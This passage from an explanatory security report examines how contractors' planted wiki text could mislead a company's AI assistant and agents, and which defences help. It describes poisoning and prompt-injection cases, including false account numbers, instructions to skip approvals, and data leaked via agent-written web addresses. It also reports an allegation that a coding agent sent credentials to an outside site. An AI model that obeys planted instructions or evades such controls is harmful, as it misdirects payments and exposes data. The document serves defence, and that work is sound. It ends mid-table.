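Dunmore's contractor has passed a background check and signs in with a company account. If Dunmore therefore gave the contractor an employee's trust value of 1, MemSentry would no longer automatically block the contractor's edits. The value would stay at 1 even if the contractor turned dishonest or someone stole the account. If Dunmore instead treated the contractor as an outside partner, with a trust value of 0.5, even routine factual edits would go to a reviewer, because MemSentry automatically accepts such edits only from sources above 0.5. If Dunmore's 12 contractors each made 10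 edits a day and each review took three minutes, the reviews would take six hours a day.

The reviewer would not see every edit that matters either. Suppose the contractor, trusted as an employee, tells the assistant to skip the approval steps. MemSentry's table of risks gives a policy override an s of 0.80, which is high enough for review. A new account number would probably count as an operational fact, with an s of 0.10. If the contractor may edit the page and the change affects only one of 20 systems, the score is

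0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.035,

and MemSentry accepts it. Dunmore could prevent this by marking the supplier page as critical, because MemSentry sends even harmless-looking changes to critical systems for review. That works only if someone has thought to mark the page.

The classifiers also had trouble when one detail changed the meaning. Roy and Basu wrote ten pairs of almost identical requests that called for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asked to record a new rating for a server, but only one version had the owner's approval attached. The best of the four classifiers judged both requests correctly in three pairs, and two classifiers did so in none.

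### Why false statements are harder to catch

A planted instruction gives a filter a command to look for, but a false statement needs no unusual wording. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a filter for false statements that shows the difficulty. They noticed that PoisonedRAG's planted passages contain unusually many words from the question and the false answer. Their filter has a small model draft an answer from each passage and then calculates

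density = (uses of words that match the question or draft answer) / (number of different words in the passage).

The filter removes passages with a high density, and it worked well against PoisonedRAG. But suppose a passage on Dunmore's supplier page has 20 different words and uses matching words eight times, a density of 0.4. If the contractor changes only the account number, the draft answer changes but the density is still 0.4, so the filter must keep both versions or remove both. A short, direct and correct answer may also have a high density, so a strict threshold could remove the most useful passages on the wiki.

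Xu and colleagues see the same mismatch across the field. Many defences look for text that seems out of place, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits in with the surrounding documents. Training against planted instructions doesn't solve this problem, as shown by how readily GPT-5.5 accepted false updates.

Comparing sources is a more promising approach. Tran and colleagues describe some systems that discard passages that disagree with the majority, and others that give more weight to reliable sources. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers, so that one bad passage cannot affect how the model reads the rest. According to Xu and colleagues, however an attacker words the planted text, RobustRAG can guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of questions on one multiple-choice test, but only 31–38% when the choices are removed. The guarantee holds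 only while genuine evidence outweighs planted evidence.

Dunmore might not meet that condition. The supplier's account number may appear on only one page, with nothing to compare it to, or the three pages with copies of the wrong number may outnumber the page with the correct one. Edemacu and colleagues similarly note that systems that combine answers from several models can fail when planted passages dominate the search results. Weighting by reliability could make matters worse if the software rates pages rather than authors, because the finance department's official supplier page, which has the wrong number, would rank above an old invoice with the right one.

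Checking facts over time may suit Dunmore better. Xu and colleagues mention RAGShield, which compares numerical claims across sources and dates. A similar check could flag that the account number changed yesterday after staying the same for two years. The flag would not show whether the change was fraud or a real change of bank, but it could prompt a call to the supplier.

Other tools trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it. They could help Dunmore find the three copied pages, but only after someone noticed the error, and perhaps after the money had gone. Researchers have tested only a few defences, including RobustRAG and RAGShield, against attackers who know how the defence works, so the published results for many of the others may be too optimistic.

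### Who is responsible

Notion is responsible for the security of its systems, applications and network, and for the safety of its AI agents. Customers are responsible for passwords, access management, data usage policies and settings for external content. Planted text involves both parties' responsibilities. If the contractor's text misleads an agent, Notion's safeguards have failed, but Dunmore gave the contractor permission to edit the page.

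Customers also choose the model. Notion warns that smaller models "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection" and suggests a larger one for work that involves sensitive data or untrusted content, on the grounds that larger models are better at telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones. This is a sensible rough guide, but *INFUSE* found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on standard tests of ability, yet the attacking agents broke 99% of scenarios against each of them. Dunmore's finance manager would need attack results for each available model, and Notion's advice doesn't include any.

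Vendors have good reason to do more, because a firm with 200 staff cannot run hundreds of adaptive attacks against its assistant, retrain the model or inspect the filters. A vendor can test once and protect every customer with the same fix. It could also publish its product's attack success rates, broken down by task and number of attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. And it could stop the weakest models from running agents that read outsiders' edits, so that safety does not depend on a user noticing a warning in a menu.

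Vendors can reasonably reply that they don't know Dunmore's business. Notion cannot tell which account number is correct, whether the contractor still needs to edit the page, or which pages would do the most harm if wrong. It therefore advises customers to build agents for one purpose, give them as little access as possible, and require a person's approval before the agents use tools that change anything, and Dunmore would need those limits even with a better model.

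## Contractors as insiders and suppliers, and what vetting can establish

Narrow agents and approval steps reduce what planted text can do, but Dunmore still has to decide whom to trust with the supplier page. Companies usually decide this by vetting people and suppliers. Dunmore's finance contractor has passed a background check. How much that should reassure the firm depends on the risk, because a check can catch a convicted fraudster but can't prevent someone from using an honest contractor's stolen password.

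### Insider risk and supply-chain risk

Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access to a company's systems will harm the company, deliberately or by accident. Supply-chain risk comes from relying on other organisations, including their products, services and suppliers. Dunmore's contractor becomes an insider when the IT department creates the account. If the contractor works for an agency, Dunmore also has a supply-chain risk, because it relies on the agency to recruit carefully and protect its laptops.

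VERIS, the classification scheme behind Verizon's yearly survey of data breaches, makes the same distinction. It counts independent contractors as internal, along with employees and interns, but suppliers and outsourced IT support as partners. Two people doing identical work on the supplier page could therefore be classified differently if one bills Dunmore directly and the other works for an agency.

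Insider risk is the better term for how a contractor's text gets into the wiki, because the contractor uses rights that Dunmore granted. Once colleagues and AI tools rely on that text without checking it, the problem is closer to supply-chain risk. A company that treats contractors only as suppliers may send their agency a security questionnaire and never check which pages each contractor can edit.

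### A wiki page compared with a software package

A software package is a ready-made piece of code that programmers build into their own products. An attacker who gets harmful code into a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. A planted wiki page works similarly, because its text arrives through a channel people trust and then reappears in other people's work.

Package users have more protection. The publisher issues each version as a numbered release and can sign it by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A programmer can stick to one version and record its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If someone alters the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops.

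| | Software package | Wiki page |
|---|---|---|
| When a change takes effect | When the user installs a new release | Often within minutes of the edit |
| Evidence of origin | A signature, if the publisher uses one | An account name in the page history |
| Check for unexpected changes | The hash | Usually none |
| Way to find who is affected | A list of installed packages | A log of the assistant's answers, if the company keeps one |
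| Correction | The publisher withdraws the release and issues another | Someone edits the page, but copies elsewhere remain |

Signatures would not solve Dunmore's problem, because the contractor is allowed to edit the supplier page and so could validly sign a false account number. Similarly, in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders put harmful code into an update that the company then validly signed and sent to customers. A release step would help more, because it leaves time for a second person to look at the change before anyone relies on it.

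### Malicious contractors

OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model through a third-party contractor. That description alone would fit a dishonest contractor, an impostor, an outsider with a stolen login or a careless person, and each needs a different remedy.

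The incidents described here show how people have misused or exposed contractors' access, which is only the first stage of an attack on a company's assistant. None of them involved planted wiki content.

The best-documented case of bribery concerns Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025 Coinbase announced in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer data. The criminals used the data to trick customers into sending them money, and demanded $20 million from Coinbase. The company refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. Fortune (2025) reported an expected cost of $180 million to $400 million. The stolen material also included internal documents and training material that support agents could open, according to HCAMag's *'We said no'*.

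Some of the agents worked in India for TaskUs, a Texas-based outsourcing company. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, describes a lawsuit alleging that one employee began stealing data in September 2024 and, with an accomplice, recruited others. The criminals allegedly paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account, and the employee sometimes took 200 in a day. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so 25 photos at that price would bring in more than a year's pay.

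Coinbase told regulators that the breach affected more than 69,000 customers. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data, and denies the lawsuit's wider claims. TaskUs fired 226 staff at the site in January 2025. Cluley (2026) reported in *Coinbase insider who sold customer data to criminals arrested in India* that Coinbase ended its relationship with TaskUs, and that Indian police later arrested a former support agent in Hyderabad.

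The agents had legitimate access. They took the data from systems they needed for their jobs, according to a Coinbase filing that White quotes. Dunmore's contractor also needs the supplier page, so a bribed contractor could change an account number without exceeding the permissions the job requires.

Revenge can be a motive too. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against twin brothers who had worked at Opexus, which supplies software that US government agencies use to handle records requests and investigations. Prosecutors allege that Opexus dismissed both on 18 February 2025, and that one of them used access that still worked to delete about 96 databases of government information. This case is closer to wiki tampering than the Coinbase case is, because it involved destroying records rather than copying them. The alleged deletion also took place after the dismissal,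 so cutting off access sooner would have prevented more harm than another interview before hiring.

### False identities

North Korea's government earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under other people's names. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops online at her home, so workers abroad appeared to be logging in from the United States.

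A background check can miss a stolen identity. KnowBe4, a US company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check. The check found no problems because it covered the American whose identity the worker had stolen. The photo on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 noticed when the worker's new laptop began loading malware, and said it lost no data.

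Most of these workers want wages, though some have also stolen data and demanded payment for it. An impostor at Dunmore might edit the wiki accurately for a year and then change the account number on the supplier page. The page history would attribute that change to the person whose name the impostor was using, who had never heard of the company.

### Hijacked accounts

When an attacker hijacks a contractor's account, the contractor may have done nothing dishonest, and the attacker has never been vetted. According to the Justice Department, Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that compromised more than 165 organisations through a US cloud storage provider. The provider was Snowflake. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, reported in June 2024 that the attackers logged in with passwords that malware had stolen earlier. The accounts lacked multifactor login,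 which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In several cases the malware had infected contractors' own computers, which they also used for games and pirated software.

Attackers can also get a password by asking for it. The Justice Department's *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies* describes a group that broke into at least a dozen companies by sending fraudulent text messages, and stole at least $8 million in virtual currency from individuals. Tyler Buchanan, a member of the group, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to aggravated identity theft.

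A hijacker does not always need a person's login. Nudge Security, which sells tools for monitoring workplace software, describes a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel in which the attacker used a stolen access token. A Vercel employee had granted the token to Context.ai, an outside AI tool. At Dunmore, an attacker with a similar token could edit pages through a connected application even if every contractor had a strong password.

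### Careless contractors

An honest contractor may paste a web guide containing a hidden instruction into a workspace, or connect an AI tool that the company has never approved. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED report of 29 October 2026 that alleges a case of the second kind. WIRED's unnamed sources said that an Accenture contractor connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then ran on a Defense Department network for two months.

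The sources say that the contractor gave the agent login details so that it could write code and set up servers. The agent had administrative access and saved code into the system. It also appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, which had a flaw that could let hackers steer coding agents into stealing credentials. The sources also say that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, although contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours.

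Accenture disputes the account, which is based on anonymous sources. It told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations, but it did not name the investigator. The Defense Department declined to comment on its networks.

If Dunmore's contractor did the same with the wiki, the agent would have the contractor's edit rights, and the page history would show its edits under the contractor's name. Notion's rule that restricted members cannot link other apps might not prevent this, because an agent with the contractor's password could log in as the contractor. Text on an outside website could then lead the agent to change a page that Dunmore's own assistant reads.

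Contractors can also be careless by leaving something undone. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* that the FBI removed a different Accenture contractor from its work in October 2026. The bureau's cyber chief said that intruders got in because the contractor had not installed an available security patch. The intruders may have seen sensitive information about employees.

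### How many breaches involve third parties

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from a dataset running from October 2024 to November 2025. Third parties had some involvement in 48% of them. The share in the previous report was 30%, an increase of

(48 − 30) / 30 = 60%.

A year earlier it had been 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

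Few of these cases need involve a contractor with an account. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists the three situations that Verizon counts:

- attackers exploit a weakness in a supplier's product that the company uses;
- attackers break into a supplier that stores the company's data;
- attackers break into a supplier that has a connection to the company's systems, and use it to get in.

If someone hijacked a Dunmore account from an agency's laptop, the breach would resemble the third situation. A dishonest agency contractor fits less well, because nobody has broken into the agency. Verizon's separate category of "privilege misuse", for people who abuse access they legitimately hold, is closer to the Coinbase case. Privilege misuse made up 3% of breaches.

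Verizon also counts an event as a breach only if data has definitely reached someone who should not have it. Suppose a false account number on the supplier page sends £40,000 to a fraudster. Dunmore has lost money, but nobody has seen any confidential data, so Verizon would class the event as an incident and leave it out of the 48%. The figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how often outsiders plant false text.

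The industry breakdown is more useful to a pump manufacturer. Third parties were involved in 61% of breaches in manufacturing, while people inside the organisation were responsible for 5%. For small and medium-sized businesses, the third-party share was 55% and the insider share rounded to zero. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect these comparisons. Small firms may also be worse at noticing when someone misuses legitimate access, which would make insiders look rarer than they are.

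TechTarget quotes Verizon's finding that many third-party incidents result from weak login security or from accounts with more permissions than they need. Suppliers can be slow to fix both. Only 23% of third-party organisations fully corrected missing or poorly secured multifactor login on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and badly set permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems.

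### Vetting in practice

Three widely used standards describe what a company should check. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies that other organisations can adopt. NIST's SP 800-161 applies many of the same controls to suppliers. ISO 27001 is an international standard that a company can be certified against. The law might not require Dunmore to follow any of them, but a large customer could ask for an ISO 27001 certificate.

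**Identity checks.** The checker has to confirm that the identity exists, that the document is genuine, and that the person presenting it is its owner. SP 800-53 covers this in control IA-12. Confirming ownership is the hardest part to do remotely, and KnowBe4's process failed there. Dunmore could meet the contractor in person, or compare their face on a live call with an identity document. It could also repeat the comparison on the first working day, in case someone else took the interview, and send the laptop only to an address it has confirmed.

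SP 800-53's control PS-3 calls for screening people before they get access, and again under conditions the organisation sets. ISO 27001's control 6.1 calls for background checks in proportion to the sensitivity of the information and the risk. These checks typically cover criminal records, past employers and qualifications.

A background check can find only convictions from the period it covers. The Opexus brothers both pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included hacking offences. Many employers look back only seven years, so such a check in 2023 would have missed the convictions, though a longer one might have found them. No background check could have shown that a support agent with a clean record would accept a bribe after a year in the job.

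An agency that supplies a contractor normally does the screening. Under control PS-7 of SP 800-53, organisations must set security requirements for outside providers' staff and make the provider report when someone with access leaves or changes jobs. SP 800-161 extends screening to contractors' personnel and applies the same requirement to subcontractors. ISO 27001 covers suppliers in controls 5.19 to 5.22.

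Dunmore should ask the agency who will use each account, who employs that person, and what checks the agency made and when. For the wiki, the most important question is who will use each account. If the agency vets one consultant and then lets three colleagues share the login, the vetting covers only one of the four, and the page history won't show which of them made an edit.

Dataminr, which sells threat monitoring, argues that questionnaires and annual assessments show a supplier's security only at one point in time. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the TaskUs allegations support it. A questionnaire that TaskUs completed in August 2024 could not have mentioned thefts that allegedly began in September.

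The contract can ban shared accounts and unapproved AI tools, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and require the same of subcontractors. ISO 27001's control 5.20 covers these terms. A breach gives Dunmore grounds to end the contract or claim damages. Written terms also help honest contractors, who may not otherwise realise that a personal agent is a problem. But Dunmore can act on a violation only if it finds out about it. The Pentagon already had a 72-hour reporting rule, and the dispute with WIRED's sources is partly over whether Accenture followed it.

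The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends security requirements in supplier contracts, multifactor login, and the removal of inactive accounts. Multifactor login belongs in the same plan as vetting because checking a person's character doesn't stop someone else from using their password.

| Step | Main controls | Malicious contractor | False identity | Hijacked account | Careless contractor |
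|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | SP 800-53 IA-12 | Makes the person easier to trace | Strong, if someone matches the face to the document | No effect | No effect |
| Background screening | SP 800-53 PS-3; ISO 27001 6.1 | Finds some past offences | Weak, because it may check the wrong person | No effect | Little effect |
| Supplier and subcontractor checks | SP 800-53 PS-7; SP 800-161; ISO 27001 5.19, 5.21 and 5.22 | Some effect | Some, if the agency checks identity well | Some, if the agency secures its laptops | Some, if the agency trains its staff |
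| Contract terms | ISO 27001 5.20 | Some deterrence | Little effect | Faster reporting | Clear rules on AI tools |
| Multifactor login | SP 800-53 IA-2; ISO 27001 8.5 | No effect | No effect | Strong | Little effect |
| Training | SP 800-53 AT-2; ISO 27001 6.3 | No effect | No effect | Fewer people give away passwords | Probably the most useful step |

The ratings are judgements based on how each step works, not measured success rates. Nothing in the table reliably stops a malicious contractor who uses their real name and has no record. A high trust score for anyone who has passed vetting, which MemSentry allows, is therefore a weak basis for accepting an edit.

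### Whether contractors are riskier than employees

Employees do most of the same things as contractors. TaskUs alleged that Coinbase's own employees were involved in the thefts, but gave no details. KnowBe4 hired its impostor as an employee. Global Village Space's *US cybersecurity chief leaked sensitive files to ChatGPT* relays a Politico report about the head of the agency responsible for protecting US government networks. Verizon found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through accounts the company did not provide. Unapproved AI use was the third most common kind of non-malicious insider action in its data-loss records, and people most often submitted source code.

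Verizon's figures can't settle which group is riskier, because VERIS puts employees and independent contractors in the same internal category. But Dunmore's headcount shows what is at stake. Suppose each of its 12 contractors is k times as likely as each of its 200 employees to cause an incident. The contractors' share of incidents is then

12k / (12k + 200).

If contractors and employees are equally risky, contractors cause about 6% of incidents. If contractors are five times as risky, they cause 23%. Contractors would have to be nearly 17 times as risky to cause half. A policy that restricts contractors but lets every employee edit the supplier page would leave most of the risk in place under a wide range of assumptions.

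Still, there are reasons to check contractors differently. Dunmore may not have seen an agency's screening results or be able to inspect its laptops, and the agency might replace one person with another. The IT department may also not be told when a contract ends. These gaps in what Dunmore knows and controls don't always depend on whether someone is an employee. A freelancer who has worked in the office for six years on a company laptop may present fewer of them than an employee who joined remotely on Monday.

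The objection is therefore right about access, but it does not mean that Dunmore can skip the extra checks. The firm can use a person's employment status to work out who vetted them and whom to ask for proof. Permission to edit a page should depend on whether the person's work requires it and how much harm a wrong edit could do, rather than on employment status. By that test, the finance contractor has a better claim to edit the supplier page than an accountant who never deals with suppliers, but the Finance teamspace lets both of them edit it.

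## Separating contractors' pages from what the assistant trusts

Segregation is meant to stop less trusted text from steering actions taken with greater authority. Dunmore's contractor could still write about supplier payments, and the finance manager could still read those pages. But an agent using the finance manager's permissions would not pay an invoice based only on what the contractor wrote.

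### The integrity rule

In the 1970s, the US military's rules for shared computers dealt mainly with who could read secrets. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, dealt with who could change information, directly or through someone else. Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level, I, and set two conditions:

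- a program may read a file only if I(program) ≤ I(file);
- a program may change a file only if I(file) ≤ I(program).

If a program copies text from file A to file B, then

I(B) ≤ I(program) ≤ I(A).

The same holds for every later copy, so text can never reach a file more trusted than the one it came from.

Secrecy rules let a senior person read junior files but not the reverse, which is the opposite of what integrity rules allow. If the finance manager is at level 2 and the contractor is at level 1, the manager's assistant obeys the secrecy rule but breaks the integrity rule when it reads the contractor's page. The vendors' promise that an assistant reads only what its user may read is a secrecy rule, so it does not protect against planted text.

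Ordinary permission lists don't fill the gap, because they control who changes a file but not what that person relied on when changing it. MITRE compares a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison hidden in food. Blocking an attacker from editing a file doesn't protect it if the attacker can edit the material its authorized editors rely on.

Under the strict rule, the manager's assistant could not read any page that a contractor can edit. Biba also described a milder version, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted file it has read. For an assistant, this becomes

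trust(output) = min(trust of each source used).

An answer gets the trust level of its least trusted source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version of this rule, which records everyone who could have written each source. If Ann and Bob can edit one page, and Bob and the contractor can edit another, then the possible writers of an answer based on both pages are Ann, Bob and the contractor, even if the contractor hasn't edited anything.

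Biba warned that the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose the power to do its job by reading the wrong file, and can recover only by starting again. Suppose contractors can edit 3,000 of Dunmore's 5,000 pages, and each answer uses ten passages drawn evenly from the wiki. The chance that none of the ten comes from a page a contractor can edit is

(2,000 / 5,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001.

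Only about one answer in 10,000 would count as fully trusted, so an agent that needed trusted answers to pay invoices would hardly ever pay one. If contractors could edit only 40 pages, 92% of answers would count as fully trusted. These numbers are rough because real answers draw on related pages, but Dunmore clearly has to reduce how many pages contractors can edit before the rule is usable.

### Counting pages and readers

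Suppose all 200 staff can retrieve those 3,000 pages through the assistant. This gives 600,000 pairs of a page where a contractor could plant text and an employee whose assistant might read it. Dunmore then limits contractors to the 40 pages their work requires, and those pages to the 15 staff who use them.

| Arrangement | Pages contractors can edit | Staff who can retrieve them | Page-reader pairs |
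|---|---|---|---|
| Before segregation | 3,000 | 200 | 600,000 |
| Fewer readers only | 3,000 | 15 | 45,000 |
| Fewer pages only | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Both | 40 | 15 | 600 |

The number of pairs falls by 99.9%, but it measures opportunities for an attack rather than the probability of one. The supplier page is one of the 40 and the finance manager is one of the 15, so the most dangerous pair for payments remains. If a dishonest contractor always meant to change that account number, the risk of a false payment is unchanged. The reduction helps more against a hidden instruction that a contractor pastes in by accident, or an attacker who would accept any employee's access.

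### Restricting what contractors can edit

The simplest option is to give contractors their own teamspace. Notion lets a teamspace's owner make it closed or private, and stop members from adding guests to sensitive teamspaces. Confluence limits each guest to one space, so Dunmore could create a space for contractors' work. Dunmore could also add contractors only to a project site in SharePoint and share only a project folder with them in Google Drive.

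Putting contractors in a separate teamspace keeps them out of everyone else's pages. However, an assistant still reads both teamspaces if its user belongs to both, and anyone can copy a contractor's text into the main wiki. With a separate workspace, assistants can't read both unless someone connects the two, but staff have to search in two places.

Contractors who need to read a shared teamspace can have view or comment rights by default. In Notion, members and restricted members share one default, so giving contractors a separate default requires a permission group, a named set of people who receive the same access. Dunmore would take these steps, following Notion's method.

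1. Create a group containing the finance staff but not the contractor.
2. Lower the Finance teamspace's default from Can edit to Can view.
3. Add the group to the teamspace with Can edit.
4. Give the contractor Can edit on the supplier page alone.

| Person and page | Teamspace default | Group's level | Personal level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, any finance page | Can view | Can edit | None | Can edit |
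| Contractor, most finance pages | Can view | None | None | Can view |
| Contractor, supplier page | Can view | None | Can edit | Can edit |

The contractor can now edit five pages, including the four sub-pages, instead of 300. Custom group permissions require Notion's Enterprise plan, so a firm without it may have to set access person by person. Someone should also check pages that have their own permissions, because they may not follow the new default. "Can view" is safer than "Can comment" if the assistant reads comments.

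None of this protects the supplier page itself. To protect it, Dunmore could require an employee to approve each change before it goes live. The contractor would have Can view on the live page and Can edit on a draft that the assistant cannot read, and an accountant would copy accepted changes to the live page. This works with ordinary permissions in any product that separates viewing from editing. A Confluence guest has access to only one space, so the live page would need its own edit restriction.

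In terms of the integrity rule, the accountant raises the text from the contractor's level to the accountant's own. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a programming language for AI agents, calls this endorsement and makes it an explicit step that others can audit. Endorsement is only as good as the accountant's check. For a new account number, that means ringing the supplier on a phone number from an older record. Pasting the draft as plain text would reveal any white text on a white background.

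Reviewing all 120 edits that the 12 contractors make each day would take about six hours, as calculated for MemSentry. If only three of those edits concern payments, reviewing just those would take nine minutes plus any phone calls.

### Restricting what the assistant reads

Dunmore could instead let contractors edit freely and exclude their pages from the index or from a particular agent's access. The owner of a Notion Custom Agent controls which pages it can access, and Notion recommends read-only access unless the agent has to edit. A payments agent could have access to the approval policy and a locked list of bank details, but none of the 40 pages contractors can edit. A personal agent is harder to restrict because it can read whatever its user can.

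Another approach is to filter by author. Meta's design guide *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests this for an agent that writes and runs code inside a company, with people reviewing anything the filter wrongly excludes. Notion already stores authors with each passage in its index, but its list of agent safeguards doesn't include such a filter. The filter should check everyone who has edited the page since its last review. If it checked only the latest editor, the contractor's account number would pass after an accountant fixed a typo on the page.

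Excluding contractors' pages from what the assistant reads keeps out both planted instructions and false statements, unless someone copies them to a page it does read. It also keeps out the correct information that contractors write.

If Dunmore wants to keep using those pages, it can add a note to each answer showing where the information came from, so the finance manager can see when a contractor has changed the account number. Biba's audit version of the low-water mark works similarly. It records the least trusted source that could have influenced each file, but doesn't block anything.

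Copilot already links to its sources, but in the ConfusedPilot study, planted text made it omit the link. Software outside the model should therefore use the page's edit history to add a note saying who wrote the text. Xu and colleagues describe a research system, Proof-Carrying Answers, that goes further by cryptographically tying each answer to its evidence. However, if an employee pastes a contractor's text into a new page, that page's history shows the employee instead of the contractor. The note also doesn't help when an agent acts before anyone has read it.

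The most demanding option is to use separate agents for trusted and untrusted material. One agent reads contractors' pages but has no tools for changing or sending anything, while another makes payments and never reads those pages. The reading agent should pass on only something narrow, such as yes or no, because a free-text summary may contain a planted instruction.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how restrictions spread through groups of agents under a rule like the low-water mark. Most of their experiments used 1,000 tasks with 20 tool calls each. Restrictions spread less when the researchers assigned the tools that introduced them to particular agents instead of scattering those tools across the group. Using more agents also helped, but in some designs the number of connections to monitor grew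 with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation used no language models, so it doesn't show how well real agents would cope with the restrictions.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Staff will copy text between teamspaces regardless of policy, so Dunmore should also limit what an agent can do after reading planted content. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

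**No open web access.** Administrators can turn off web search in Notion and make its agents ask permission before they visit websites or connect to outside tools. Turning off search may still leave another tool able to open pages, as the Rovo demonstration showed. Dunmore could check for this by asking its agent to open a harmless address on the firm's website and then looking for the request in the site's log.

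**Approved addresses only.** If the payments agent needs the bank's website, Dunmore can allow that address and no others. In the Notion and Rovo demonstrations, the agent leaked data inside web addresses it had written itself. Meta therefore suggests letting agents visit only addresses that come from trusted sources. An approved site can still leak data if outsiders can see what people submit to it, as on a public forum.

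Notion advises requiring human approval for tools that change anything, and suggests starting with the strictest settings for agents that run in the background. Approval should come before the action takes effect. In the 2026 Notion demonstration, the data had already gone when the user was asked to approve. If a finance manager is asked only whether to pay a supplier £40,000, they will probably say yes. The approval screen should also show the account number, when it last changed and who changed it.

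People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Meta also warns that a user may confirm blindly. Dunmore could require approval only for payments, messages to outsiders and changes to approval steps.

Meta's rule of two helps a company decide when approval is necessary. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

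- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes inside the company, such as deleting an approval step.

Dunmore's payments agent currently has all three properties. It needs private data and access to the payment system to do its job. The firm could remove the untrustworthy input by letting the agent read only pages that contractors cannot edit. Or it could have the agent prepare each payment and leave the finance manager to send it. An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

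Meta gives no test results for the rule and says the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers. An agent that can only read and reply satisfies the rule, but it could still give the finance manager the wrong account number.

### Tracking and isolating untrusted text

Two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, build the integrity rule into the agent. Both use information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data, and checks the label before the agent acts. Unlike filters, they don't have to detect planted instructions.

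CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two language models. As Garby and colleagues describe it, a privileged model plans the work and writes code to carry it out, but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text and returns values, but cannot use tools.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program to open the supplier page, find the account number and make the payment.
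2. The quarantined model reads the page and returns the account number.
3. The software labels the number as coming from a page that a contractor can edit.
4. Before paying, the software checks whether company policy allows a payment that uses a number with that label.

An instruction on the page to email the payroll files would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. A false account number would reach the policy check. A policy that refused account numbers from pages contractors can edit would stop the fraud, but it would also refuse correct numbers from those pages.

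*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attackers who adapted their text after each attempt. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share it completed of a set of banking tasks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), separating the models without tracking did not stop planted false data, and only CaMeL's strictest tracking stopped all of it.

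CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Suppose a program changes a value only when a salary is above a certain figure. If the value stays the same, CaMeL does not mark it as depending on the salary, although anyone who sees it can tell that the salary was not above the figure. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a system with computer-checked proofs that rule out such leaks. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

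FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses a single model as the planner and hides untrusted text from it. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planner can pass the stored text to another tool, or have an isolated model read it and give a limited answer, such as yes or no. An answer that short can't carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to see it. The software permits actions with serious consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take them.

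The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The table excludes attacks that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successful.

| Agent | Successful attacks, all tasks | Office tasks completed | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 99% |
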